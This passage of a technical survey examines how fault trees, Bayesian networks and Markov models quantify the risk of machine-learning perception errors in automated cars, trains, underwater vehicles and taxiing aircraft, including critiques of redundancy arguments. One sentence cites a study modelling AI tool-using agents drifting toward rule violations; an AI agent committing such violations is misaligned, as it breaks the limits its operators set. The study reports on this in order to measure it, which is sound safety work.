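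The result depends strongly on $r$. If the probability that one miss follows another is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the value in the detector's row falls to $6.9 \times 10^{-9}$ and the whole tree meets the target, although the error rate per image is still 1 per cent. The tree assumes that every long miss ends in a collision unless the emergency brake acts. When a worst-case assumption like this makes the bound too high, *The missing link* suggests simulating randomly chosen drives with injected misses and counting the crashes.

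An analyst can also count encounters instead of images. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, did this for driverless freight trains. Their top event is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, both miss the same one with probability 0.0016. The train meets an obstacle, or has degraded sensor data, twice in 24 hours, which gives

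$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per hour.}$$

The paper gives $6 \times 10^{-5}$, but either figure is far above the tolerable rate of $10^{-7}$. Gleirscher and colleagues so combine three modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree. An obstacle now goes undetected only if all three modules miss it, which lowers the rate to $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$, provided that all six channels fail independently. Hardware faults hardly matter, as in the tree for the car.

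This calculation leaves out image rate and error duration, which is correct only if 4 per cent is the chance of missing an obstacle throughout the train's approach. The failure probabilities that Gleirscher and colleagues rely on come from reports on image classification. A rate per image could be far too high for a whole approach if misses are scattered across images, or about right if a network that misses an obstacle in one image misses it in all of them.

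### An underwater vehicle's classifier

Analysts can also work backwards from a tolerable rate for the top event to a limit on the model's errors. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. A neural network recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The vehicle must keep a minimum distance from each object it inspects.

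The team began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to every flow of data. They identified misclassification as a cause of a "wrong value" in the flow from object detection to path planning. The consequences were erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. Their mitigations included a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

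A HAZOP row can have several causes and several consequences, so the team could not turn it directly into a fault tree. They first wrote event chains, each linking one cause to one consequence. The vehicle's planner uses the detector's output to choose waypoints, and a controller runs the thrusters to reach them, so a wrong label can bring the vehicle too close to a pipe. The chain from misclassification to loss of safe distance has three intermediate events and became one path through the tree. Other chains with the same ending became the other paths, and the team added gates where paths met.

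To set the classifier's limit, analysts choose a tolerable probability for the top event and try out different values for the basic events until they find a practical combination. Suppose the operator accepts one loss of safe distance in 1,000 missions and gives half of that to misclassification. If the vehicle classifies 20 objects per mission and a sonar check misses one wrong label in 50, the classifier may err with probability

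$$\frac{0.0005}{20 \times 0.02} = 0.00125$$

per object.

These numbers are invented, because Dong and colleagues set no target. They suggest using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but found that data on it is lacking. They also developed the argument only for classification and left location errors, late detection and tracking for later. Those errors would need their own basic events and would use part of the same allowance, so the classifier's share cannot be final until someone has estimated them.

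### From perception errors to mean time between failures

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) quantifies a whole failure-rate chain. The model, from Intel Labs and the driving-technology company Mobileye, estimates an automated vehicle's mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision.

A Type I error makes the situation look more dangerous than it is, as a false detection does. A Type II error makes it look less dangerous, as a missed vehicle does. An error is safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision about an emergency manoeuvre, and severe if it can also cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries. A traffic situation is potentially dangerous if a perception error in it will cause a collision. With $\lambda_{p_t}$ as the rate of errors of type $t$ and $p_{S_t}$ as the probability of being in a situation where that type is dangerous,

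$$\lambda = \sum_{t \in \{1,2\}} \lambda_{p_t}\, p_{S_t}, \qquad \text{MTBF} = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

This is a fault tree with two AND gates under an OR gate. The full model repeats it for each speed range and type of road.

Oboril and colleagues applied the model to following another vehicle on a German motorway. They left out Type I errors because a phantom obstacle would have to cause about a second of hard braking before a severe rear-end collision became possible, even with a car less than 20 metres behind at 130 km/h. They took the situations from highD, a dataset of 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the following car could reach it within five seconds.

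| Speed range | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |

The products add up to 0.199, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. German accident statistics give human drivers about $1.3 \times 10^5$ hours between severe motorway accidents. To reach $10^6$ hours, the vehicle may have no more than $5 \times 10^{-6}$ severe misses per hour. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 600,000 hours of recordings without a severe miss.

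They then tested the detector PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings published by Lyft. It had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame separately, which gives 12.1 misses per hour (the paper misprints the unit as seconds) and an MTBF of 1,523 seconds, or about 25 minutes. To demonstrate the method, they chose an academic detector that uses only laser data. They expect a real vehicle with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

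Counting the three events instead of the 17 frames would raise the MTBF to about 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames alike, and they plan to add duration. They also define a dangerous situation as one in which an error will cause a collision, but their measurement counts errors that will not, such as one missed frame behind a car five seconds away, which makes the estimate pessimistic.

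As with the misses and injuries in BMW's case of the partly blocked lane, multiplying the two factors is valid only if they are independent. The recordings cannot show independence, because the errors and the situations come from different sets of drives.

### Entering a generalisation bound

A measured error rate may be too low because the model has seen too few examples. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose entering a generalisation bound in the hazard analysis instead. In its usual form, the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for every model $h$ in a family $H$:

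$$\text{Error}_{true}(h) \le \text{Error}_{emp}(h) + f(H, D, \delta).$$

The first term on the right is the error measured on the training data $D$. The second is an allowance that grows with the complexity of the models that training could have produced. If the bound is too high for the hazard analysis, developers add data, including difficult cases, and retrain.

The proposal can be extremely conservative. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that even improved bounds for deep networks differ "by magnitudes" from the measured error. If the detector in the car's fault tree had a measured error of 1 per cent but a bound of 50 per cent, using the bound would raise the calculated collision rate fiftyfold, to about one in 1,000 hours. Such a bound may still help developers choose between models, because it tends to rank them in roughly the right order.

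Testing on separate data adds a much smaller margin to the measured error rate than a generalisation bound does. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2 per cent of signs. Showing this with 99.99 per cent confidence on 100,000 test images requires fewer than 149 misses. At that limit, the upper bound is about a third higher than the measured rate. A generalisation bound does not need a separate set of labelled images, but both methods assume that the data match the conditions of use. Kaindl and Kramer warn that adding hand-picked difficult cases can break that match.

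A bound on the average error also does not limit how errors are spread over time. If an analyst knows only that the detector in the car's fault tree errs in at most 1 per cent of images, all 720 errors an hour could fall in runs of exactly 20. That would cause 36 dangerous misses an hour instead of 2.1 and make the collision rate 17 times higher. To put a safe figure in the tree, the analyst needs a bound on the rate of long runs.

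### Whether a trained model has a failure rate

Many safety engineers would object to giving the detector a failure rate at all. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) explains that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure is caused by degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design, the process or something similar. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the standards apply numerical targets only to random hardware faults and treat all software faults as systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* notes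 that engineers control software faults by using stricter development methods for more critical functions, rather than by measuring a failure rate.

A trained network is deterministic software that always gets the same images wrong, so a test error of 1 per cent means only that 1 per cent of the test images are among them. Suppose a detector misses 0.5 per cent of cars by day and 5 per cent at dusk. If a tenth of the driving is at dusk, its average error is 0.95 per cent. If half is at dusk, the average is 2.75 per cent, although the network has not changed. Real shifts can be larger. GE's runway network, when trained only on morning images, had 45 times the loss on night images.

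Hardware copies also tend to wear out at different times, while every copy of a network has the same weaknesses. If a network cannot recognise a certain kind of trailer, every car that uses it will miss such trailers until someone retrains it. Schäbe argues that some systematic failures cannot be modelled with probabilities. A device that cannot withstand the high voltage of a railway's power system fails as soon as it is exposed to it, whatever its failure rate was in the laboratory. Schäbe discusses only hardware, but a road marking that always causes a network to make an error would be a similar case.

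The railway standard EN 50129 applies the same distinction to redundancy, accepting it only as protection against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the current railway standards alone are not enough to certify their train. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600 instead, a standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect learning.

The reply to this objection is that the randomness lies in the situations the system meets. As Kläs and colleagues argue, some faults remain after any development process, and they add to the real failure rate whenever an input triggers them. Engineers can therefore estimate how often that will happen. Schäbe also describes systematic failures as occurring at random times, because the environment triggers them. Dong and colleagues define the resulting rate as

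$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx,$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if the model misclassifies input $x$ and 0 otherwise. $Op(x)$ is the operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that the system will meet in use. The network determines the first factor and the surroundings determine the second.

A test by Dong and colleagues shows how hard the rate is to estimate. A simple classifier of points on a square had an ordinary test error of 1.8 per cent. Their method divides the square into small cells, estimates the error in each and weights it by the operational profile, which gave 0.49 per cent. Weighting the cells equally gave 0.30 per cent. The upper confidence limit on the 0.49 per cent estimate was the same after rounding, so it hardly allowed for the possibility that the method's assumptions were wrong. The method assumes, for example, that the available data represent the operational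 profile. Dong and colleagues admit this may not hold, because developers often collect equal numbers of examples of each class.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives the model part of the existing standards' allowance for random failures. IEC 61508's lowest safety integrity level permits a failure probability of 0.1 per demand. In the paper's example, hardware gets half of this and the algorithm gets the other 0.05, made up of 0.025 for misclassification and 0.025 for the chance that the estimates behind that figure are wrong. The strictest level permits only 0.0001, so the allowance for uncertainty would also have to shrink, which would require far more data. The example also assumes that the engineer knows the form of the data's distribution, which is not the case for road scenes.

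An analyst who accepts the objection can still use the fault tree to find cut sets, but cannot give the model's basic event a measured rate. Civil aviation practice likewise assigns no failure probability to software. The cautious choice is to treat the error as certain, which in the car's fault tree means that the detector misses the stopped vehicle on all 12 approaches an hour. For the car to meet the target of $10^{-8}$ per hour, the emergency brake could then fail at most once in 1.2 billion approaches. Nobody could show that by testing, so accepting the objection in effect means requiring a second means of detection developed to the highest standard.

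An analyst who accepts the reply can keep the measured rate but has to state the operational profile it belongs to, with separate branches for conditions such as day and dusk. The tree also needs a branch for inputs outside the profile. Kläs and colleagues treat every such input as a certain failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of them. If $p_{out}$ is the probability of such an input and $p_{test}$ the upper bound from testing, the probability of an unsafe output is at most

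$$p_{test}\,(1 - p_{out}) + p_{out}.$$

In their stop-sign example, an estimated $p_{out}$ of 0.0005 lowers the error rate allowed in testing from 0.2 to 0.15 per cent. The same term can dominate a stricter calculation. If one approach in 10,000 in the car's fault tree involves a vehicle outside the profile, the new branch adds $12 \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ collisions per hour, which is 120 times the target even if the detector never errs on the vehicles it was designed for.

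The reply is right that a deterministic network can have a meaningful failure rate, but that rate is harder to carry over to new conditions than a hardware rate. Kaindl and Kramer suggest treating a network's operating context the way hardware analysts treat temperature, since both networks and hardware fail more often in some conditions than in others. Hardware analysts can look up a factor for the environment in a table, such as the 40 in the Department of Defense's example. No comparable table exists for networks, so a measured error rate belongs in the fault tree only for conditions that the test data cover.

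## Bayesian networks and Markov models of changing conditions

A fault tree multiplies the probabilities under an AND gate, which is correct only if the events are independent. If fog makes both a camera and a radar more likely to miss the same car, their misses are not independent. An analyst can draw separate branches for fog and clear weather, but five such conditions need 32 branches. A standard fault tree shows which events must coincide, but not their order or how long each lasts. Bayesian networks handle shared causes better, and Markov models handle order and duration.

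### Fog, a camera and a radar

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, which safety analysts usually draw from cause to effect. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. The probability that every variable has a particular value is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle. In the Bayesian network, arrows run from "fog" to "camera misses" and "radar misses", and from each of those to "collision". The numbers in this example are invented, and real radar usually works better in fog than the example assumes.

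| | Clear (98% of approaches) | Fog (2% of approaches) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the vehicle | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Radar misses the vehicle | 0.005 | 0.10 |

| Sensors that miss the vehicle | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 |
| One or neither | 0 |

Within each kind of weather, the two sensors fail independently. The probability that both miss is therefore

$$0.98 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.00085,$$

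and the probability of a collision is 0.8 times that, or about one in 1,500 approaches. An analyst who ignored fog would multiply the sensors' average miss rates, 0.0178 and 0.0069, and get one collision in 10,000 approaches. The correct figure is seven times higher, and 94 per cent of the collisions happen in fog.

The network can also infer causes from effects. After a camera miss, the probability of fog rises from 2 to 45 per cent, which raises the probability that the radar also misses from 0.0069 to 0.048. This makes $\beta$ 0.038 in a worksheet row for the camera. Using the radar's average miss rate instead would give 0.0055 and therefore far too much architectural credit.

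If $f$ is the share of approaches in fog, and $c$ and $r$ are the miss probabilities of camera and radar, the error from ignoring fog is

$$P(\text{both miss}) - P(\text{camera})\,P(\text{radar}) = f(1-f)(c_{fog}-c_{clear})(r_{fog}-r_{clear}).$$

The difference is positive whenever fog harms both sensors, but its size depends on the invented numbers. If fog were ten times rarer, ignoring it would understate the risk by a factor of 2.3. If fog did not affect the radar, ignoring it would not change the estimate.

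A condition can greatly affect a system without being an important shared cause of failure. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) modelled a two-sensor perception system both as a fault tree and as a Bayesian network, using data that do not come from a real system. Dense traffic impairs one sensor directly and the other only by hiding more objects from it. The system misses an object 9.6 times as often in dense traffic as in light traffic. But their tables imply that the overall miss probability is only about 6 per cent higher than if the sensors failed independently, because dense traffic raises the second sensor's miss rate only from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent.

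Arrows from cause to effect also help an analyst to judge a proposed safeguard. In another example by Gansch and colleagues, a camera-based detector misses 5.5 per cent of objects overall, and brightening every image would raise that to about 5.9 per cent with the weather unchanged. The test data could lead engineers to expect an improvement, because the detector misses only 4.8 per cent of objects in bright images, but those images mostly come from sunny days, when the detector does well anyway.

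BMW's engineers built a separate Bayesian network for each hazardous situation. Werling and colleagues prefer these networks to fault trees for detailed analysis partly because a tree's events either happen or don't, whereas a detection distance can take any value. Their networks can also connect the chance of an error to its severity. Trucks, for example, can be harder to track because of their length, and hitting one causes different injuries from hitting a car.

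A Bayesian network accounts only for the dependences that its builders include. In a simplified example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. With an allowance for the small sample, and assuming that the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per encounter. Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that blinds all three sensors, the true failure probability is ten times higher, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case.

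Rauschenbach and Nuffer used Bayesian networks for a probabilistic failure mode and effects analysis, according to *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022).

### Updating the risk during a drive

A vehicle can also feed observations into a Bayesian network while it drives, so the estimated risk changes with conditions. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) combines such a network with SafeML, a runtime monitor that tests whether a classifier's input resembles its training data.

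The case study is a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven one at a set distance. A neural network reads the road signs. SafeML compares the colour values in each image with those in training images of the sign the network identified. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must change to become the other. SafeML uses repeated random sampling to estimate the probability that a distance that large would arise by chance. If the probability is less than 1 per cent, it flags the image as unfamiliar.

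The Bayesian network receives this flag, the sign as read, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurements. It returns probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". The table shows three of the six.

| SafeML flag | Speed compared with the limit as read | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
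| No | Below | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| No | Above | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Yes | Below | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Yes | Above | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Without SafeML, "fully safe" remained the most likely state when the classifier misread a sign and the vehicle was exceeding the real limit. When SafeML raised a flag, "critical ML failure" became the most likely state, and the vehicle switched to a simpler form of cruise control. SafeML's main advantage is that this switch happened even when speed and distance looked normal.

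These results show that the flag changes the network's output, but not that the output is a correct probability of danger. In one case the vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h and the classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 60. In another, also at 40 km/h, the classifier read an 80 km/h sign correctly, but SafeML raised a false alarm. The network gave both cases a 54 per cent probability of critical failure because its inputs were the same. To validate that figure, someone would have to collect many drives for which the network gives 54 per cent and count how many were dangerous.

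Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider the false alarm harmless because the fallback is cautious, but they do not measure how often false alarms occur. Their table of results with SafeML has only ten rows, and the paper omits the probability tables inside the network. Its rule for when SafeML should flag an image is also inconsistent. The formula requires an unusual value in only one of the three colour channels, but the explanation beneath it at one point requires all three. Requiring only one would raise more false alarms, while requiring all three would miss more unfamiliar images. The method also assesses each moment separately, so it cannot distinguish a brief problem from a lasting one. Arshadizadeh and colleagues plan to add reasoning over time and to test on real hardware.

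### States, rates and an absorbing accident

A Markov model divides a system's behaviour into states and gives the rate at which the system moves from each state to the others. What happens next depends only on the current state. An accident is usually modelled as an absorbing state, which the system can enter but never leave. The probability of being in that state after 1,000 hours is therefore the probability of an accident within 1,000 hours.

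Consider a car whose detector has overlooked a hazard. Suppose the detector finds it at a rate of 4,500 per hour, which means after 0.8 seconds on average, while a crash occurs at a rate of 500 per hour. The probability that the crash comes first is

$$\frac{500}{500 + 4500} = 0.10.$$

If the detector takes twice as long to find the hazard, its rate falls to 2,250 per hour and the probability of a crash rises to 0.18. The model therefore includes duration in $\beta$, but only crudely. A constant rate makes a crash as likely in the first tenth of a second as in any later one, whereas a crash in the stopped-car example in *The missing link* required 14 consecutive misses. An analyst can represent that minimum with a chain of 14 states, one for each further miss.

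Markov models can also use a different error rate for each condition. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) did this for an aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones.

Researchers turn such test results into a model by counting how often the network gives each answer for each true position. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network gave one wrong heading for 91 of 2,101 images, so the model uses a probability of 0.043 for that error. The steering controller and the physics of the aircraft then determine where the aircraft goes after each answer. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal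 Logic Specifications* (Murray, 2021) applied a similar method to a car near a pedestrian on the pavement.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the order of conditions matters. Each row gives the probabilities of the aircraft's next position.

| Light | Current position | Centre | Edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Centre | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bright | Edge | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
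| Dark | Centre | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dark | Edge | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

An aircraft that starts at the centre and takes one step in bright light and then one in the dark leaves the taxiway with probability $0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.002$. If the dark step comes first, the probability is $0.20 \times 0.001 = 0.0002$, because the aircraft can recover in the light. A fault tree that contains only the share of time spent in darkness gives the same probability for both sequences. Watson and colleagues also derive upper limits on the error probability that hold for any order of conditions, which is useful when nobody can predict the order.

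Their model draws a new error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the aircraft's position and the light. The limits therefore cover any sequence of light and dark, but they cover errors that persist from one image to the next only if the analyst adds states for them.

### Perception and driving policy at intersections

If the absorbing event is common enough, researchers can estimate every transition probability from recorded data. *SafetyDrift* (2026) does this for AI agents that use software tools, using 2,375 transitions from 285 recorded runs. In its model, an agent in a mildly risky state has a 13 per cent chance of committing a violation at the next step. Serious car crashes are too rare for this method, so models of driving usually combine measured traffic data with assumed accident rates.

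*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* models changing driving conditions with eight main states. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection or on a free stretch of road, whether it is travelling above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The rates of moving between these states come from recorded human driving. For example, hazards begin at a rate of about 171 per hour on fast, free stretches.

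Each of the four braking states contains smaller states for a hazard that the car detects in time, overlooks or detects late, plus an absorbing accident state. An accident counts as serious at high speed and minor at low speed. Accidents can result from errors in perception or in the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond. In this model, the policy includes any safety monitor that checks its decisions.

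The researchers solved the model for 9,100 hours of driving, a little over a year without a break.

| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000; policy is perfect after timely detection | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Policy fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour; perception is perfect | 0.012 | just over 0.02 |
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000; policy fails at $10^{-5}$ per hour | 0.018 | 0.03 |
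| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000; policy fails at $10^{-6}$ per hour | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The paper bases its finding that accidents are far more sensitive to the policy than to perception mainly on the first two rows. It describes the difference as two orders of magnitude, although these figures differ by factors of only 12 and about 17. The paper drew the same conclusion from the final set of ten experiments. Their results formed two groups, one with a policy failure rate of $10^{-6}$ and the other with $10^{-5}$, and other changes within each group had almost no effect. However, the second group also had a higher probability of overlooking hazards, so the gap between the groups can't be attributed to the policy alone.

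The finding depends heavily on how rare perception failures are. The researchers call failure probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 "likely very optimistic". In the experiments with perception failures alone, a tenfold increase in overlooked hazards caused about ten times as many accidents. If this proportion still holds when one hazard in 100 is overlooked, perception failures alone would cause a serious accident with a probability of about 0.01, almost as high as the worst result for the policy. A less reliable detector could easily become a larger problem than the policy.

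It depends just as much on how rarely an overlooked hazard leads to an accident. Suppose the simulated car meets one hazard a minute, far fewer than the rate for fast, free roads would suggest. In 9,100 hours it meets 546,000 hazards and overlooks one in 1,000 of them, or 546. The accident probabilities in the first row then imply that only about four in a million overlooked hazards lead to an accident. If one in 10,000 did, perception would cause more accidents than the policy does in the second row.

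One reason for this low figure is that those experiments, like the final ten, rule out any accident before the car detects the hazard. The last two rows of the table allow such accidents, and in those rows a tenfold reduction in the policy's failure rates cuts serious accidents only by a factor of three. So about 0.0047 of the probability of a serious accident does not depend on those rates, which is nearly four-fifths of the total with the better policy. Policy failures therefore dominate in some of the experiments but not all.

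The study found that errors at high speed do more harm on free roads than at intersections, while at low speed the reverse is true. This result is more robust because it holds at both assumed rates of overlooked hazards and relies partly on the measured traffic rates, though it could change in a city with different traffic.

Changing one parameter at a time can also miss effects that appear only when parameters change together. Werling and colleagues give an example with simulated data, in which a vehicle blocks part of the lane and its angle affects how a sensor detects it. In 100 tests that changed one factor at a time, the angle appeared to have no effect because two effects cancelled out at the low speed used. In 96 tests that covered every combination of high and low values, the effect was clear. An analyst should therefore vary the miss rate, the duration of misses and the accident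 rate together.

The mix of driving conditions can also change while the car stays the same. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises estimates that use a single accident probability per mile for all conditions. His illustrative example has five operating conditions, and the most dangerous one is initially expected to make up 10 per cent of the driving. The car then drives 100 miles without an accident, 45 of them in that condition. The accident-free miles slightly lower the estimated risk in every condition, but dangerous conditions now appear more common, so the overall estimate rises from 0.0023 to 0.0030 accidents per mile.

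### The risk of one error in one state

A Markov decision process adds actions and costs to a Markov model. In each state, the chosen action affects which state comes next, and some states carry a cost. Normally the actions are the controller's decisions. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, keep the controller fixed and treat the perception error as the action. In its simplest form, the risk of making error $\epsilon$ in state $s$ is then

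$$\rho(s,\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}[\text{future cost} \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{error } \epsilon \text{ now}],$$

where later errors follow an assumed error model. The researchers calculate this value backwards from the end of an encounter, because the risk in each state depends on the risks in the states that can follow.

They applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and climbs or descends to avoid them. The state includes the difference in altitude, the relative vertical speed, the previous command and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The cost is higher the smaller their vertical separation at that moment. The importance of detecting the other aircraft is

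$$w(s) = \rho(s,\text{miss}) - \rho(s,\text{detection}).$$

This weight is low when a collision is about to happen, because detection can no longer prevent it. It is highest when there is just enough time to avoid the collision.

Corso and colleagues used the weights to choose which simulated images to train on, and changed the training objective to penalise risky errors more. They then tested the detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. Choosing the images by risk reduced near mid-air collisions by 33 per cent, and combining both changes reduced them by 37 per cent. The new objective alone helped only slightly. The detector made fewer errors when errors were risky, but it was hardly more accurate overall. On a separate set of images, recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision from 0.78 to 0.79.

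A risk function of this kind could fill the $\beta$ column of a worksheet. The published version measures vertical separation, so an analyst would first have to set the cost to 1 for a near collision and 0 otherwise, which turns $\rho$ into a probability. The row's $\beta$ is then the average weight over the states in which misses occur:

$$\beta = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{miss})\,w(s).$$

The next table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

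| Time left | Share of misses | Near collision after a miss | Near collision after a detection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 s | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 s | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

In this example, $\beta$ is 0.033, and three-quarters of it comes from the 5 per cent of misses that happen with eight seconds left. A near collision follows 20 per cent of all misses, but most of those near collisions would have happened even if the aircraft had been detected at that moment. An analyst who used 0.20 as $\beta$ would attribute the effects of earlier misses to the current one. If retraining moved half of the eight-second misses to the 30-second state, $\beta$ would fall to 0.021 with no change in the total number of misses.

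The calculation must be redone when the controller changes. It also depends on the assumed future errors, which Corso and colleagues took from tests of their original detector. To allow for mistakes in that assumption, they can give more weight to the worst outcomes. In a simpler experiment that used a camera to help balance a pendulum, giving those outcomes too much weight made the results worse. If the researchers assume that everything will go wrong later, they find few states in which a correct estimate could still prevent failure.

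The method also assumes that perception has no memory, and Corso and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes systems that filter their estimates over time. For a car with a tracker, one more miss may be harmless after two misses but dangerous after thirteen. An analyst could add the number of consecutive misses to the state, but would then need enough test data to estimate the probability of another miss at each count.

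## Tests of whether redundant sensing fails independently

A car with both a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can still avoid an obstacle that one sensor misses if the other detects it. How far the extra sensor lowers $\beta$ depends on how often both miss the same obstacle. In the invented fog example, ignoring a shared cause understated the collision risk by a factor of seven. Since 2021, several groups have measured how often trained networks fail together.

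### The argument for separate channels

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye set a target of less than one dangerous perception error per $10^9$ hours. Testing the whole system against this target would take more than $10^9$ hours of recordings, about as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year. They propose building three subsystems instead, each developed separately and based on a different technology. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of the subsystems classify it as dangerous.

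A subsystem can miss a danger or report a ghost. For each type of error, the researchers assume that any two subsystems A and B satisfy

$$P(\text{both err}) \le c\,P(\text{A errs})\,P(\text{B errs}).$$

If $c$ is 1, the errors coincide no more often than independent errors would. The assumption sets only an upper limit because errors that coincide less often do no harm. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong, and there are three possible pairs. If each subsystem makes each type of error with probability at most $p$, the majority misses a danger with probability at most $3cp^2$. The same limit applies to ghosts, so the total error probability is at most $6cp^2$.

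With $c = 1$, the target of $10^{-9}$ allows each subsystem one miss and one ghost in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about $10^5$ examples (here, hours of driving) are enough to test each subsystem, compared with $10^9$ for the whole system. Some dependence between subsystems is tolerable, since a $c$ of 10 only roughly triples the data required.

They expect $c$ to be small because of sensor physics. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to harmless metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow make cameras miss objects, but they make lidar detect ghost objects because particles in the air reflect its light. They add that a car with an impaired sensor would drive slowly in heavy fog, so braking for a ghost object would do little harm.

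*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) applies similar reasoning to how a car combines its sensors. Cars traditionally merge camera, radar and lidar data into one model of the surroundings. The sensors overlap, but the model depends on all of them, so mud on the camera lens can spoil it. Weast, who worked at Mobileye's parent company Intel, proposes that the cameras build one complete model and the radar and lidar build another, each good enough to drive the car alone. Mobileye still describes its design this way in *True Redundancy*. If each channel fails dangerously once in $10^4$ hours, Weast calculates $10^8$ hours between joint failures. That is 2,000 times as long as human drivers go between injury accidents (50,000 hours in the paper).

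Neither paper measures how often the channels fail together. The physical argument also leaves out signal loss. Fog and rain can weaken a lidar's signal as well as scatter it, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of camera, lidar and radar faults. The lidar could then miss an object in the same fog that blinds the camera. The safety researcher Philip Koopman praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar would be as independent as the argument requires, according to MacSurfer's *Car safety*.

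### How correlation limits the credit

Suppose two channels each fail with probability $p$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the channels always fail together. If a variable is 1 when a channel fails and 0 otherwise, its variance is $p(1-p)$. The correlation is the covariance of the two variables divided by that variance:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both fail}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p\,(1-p).$$

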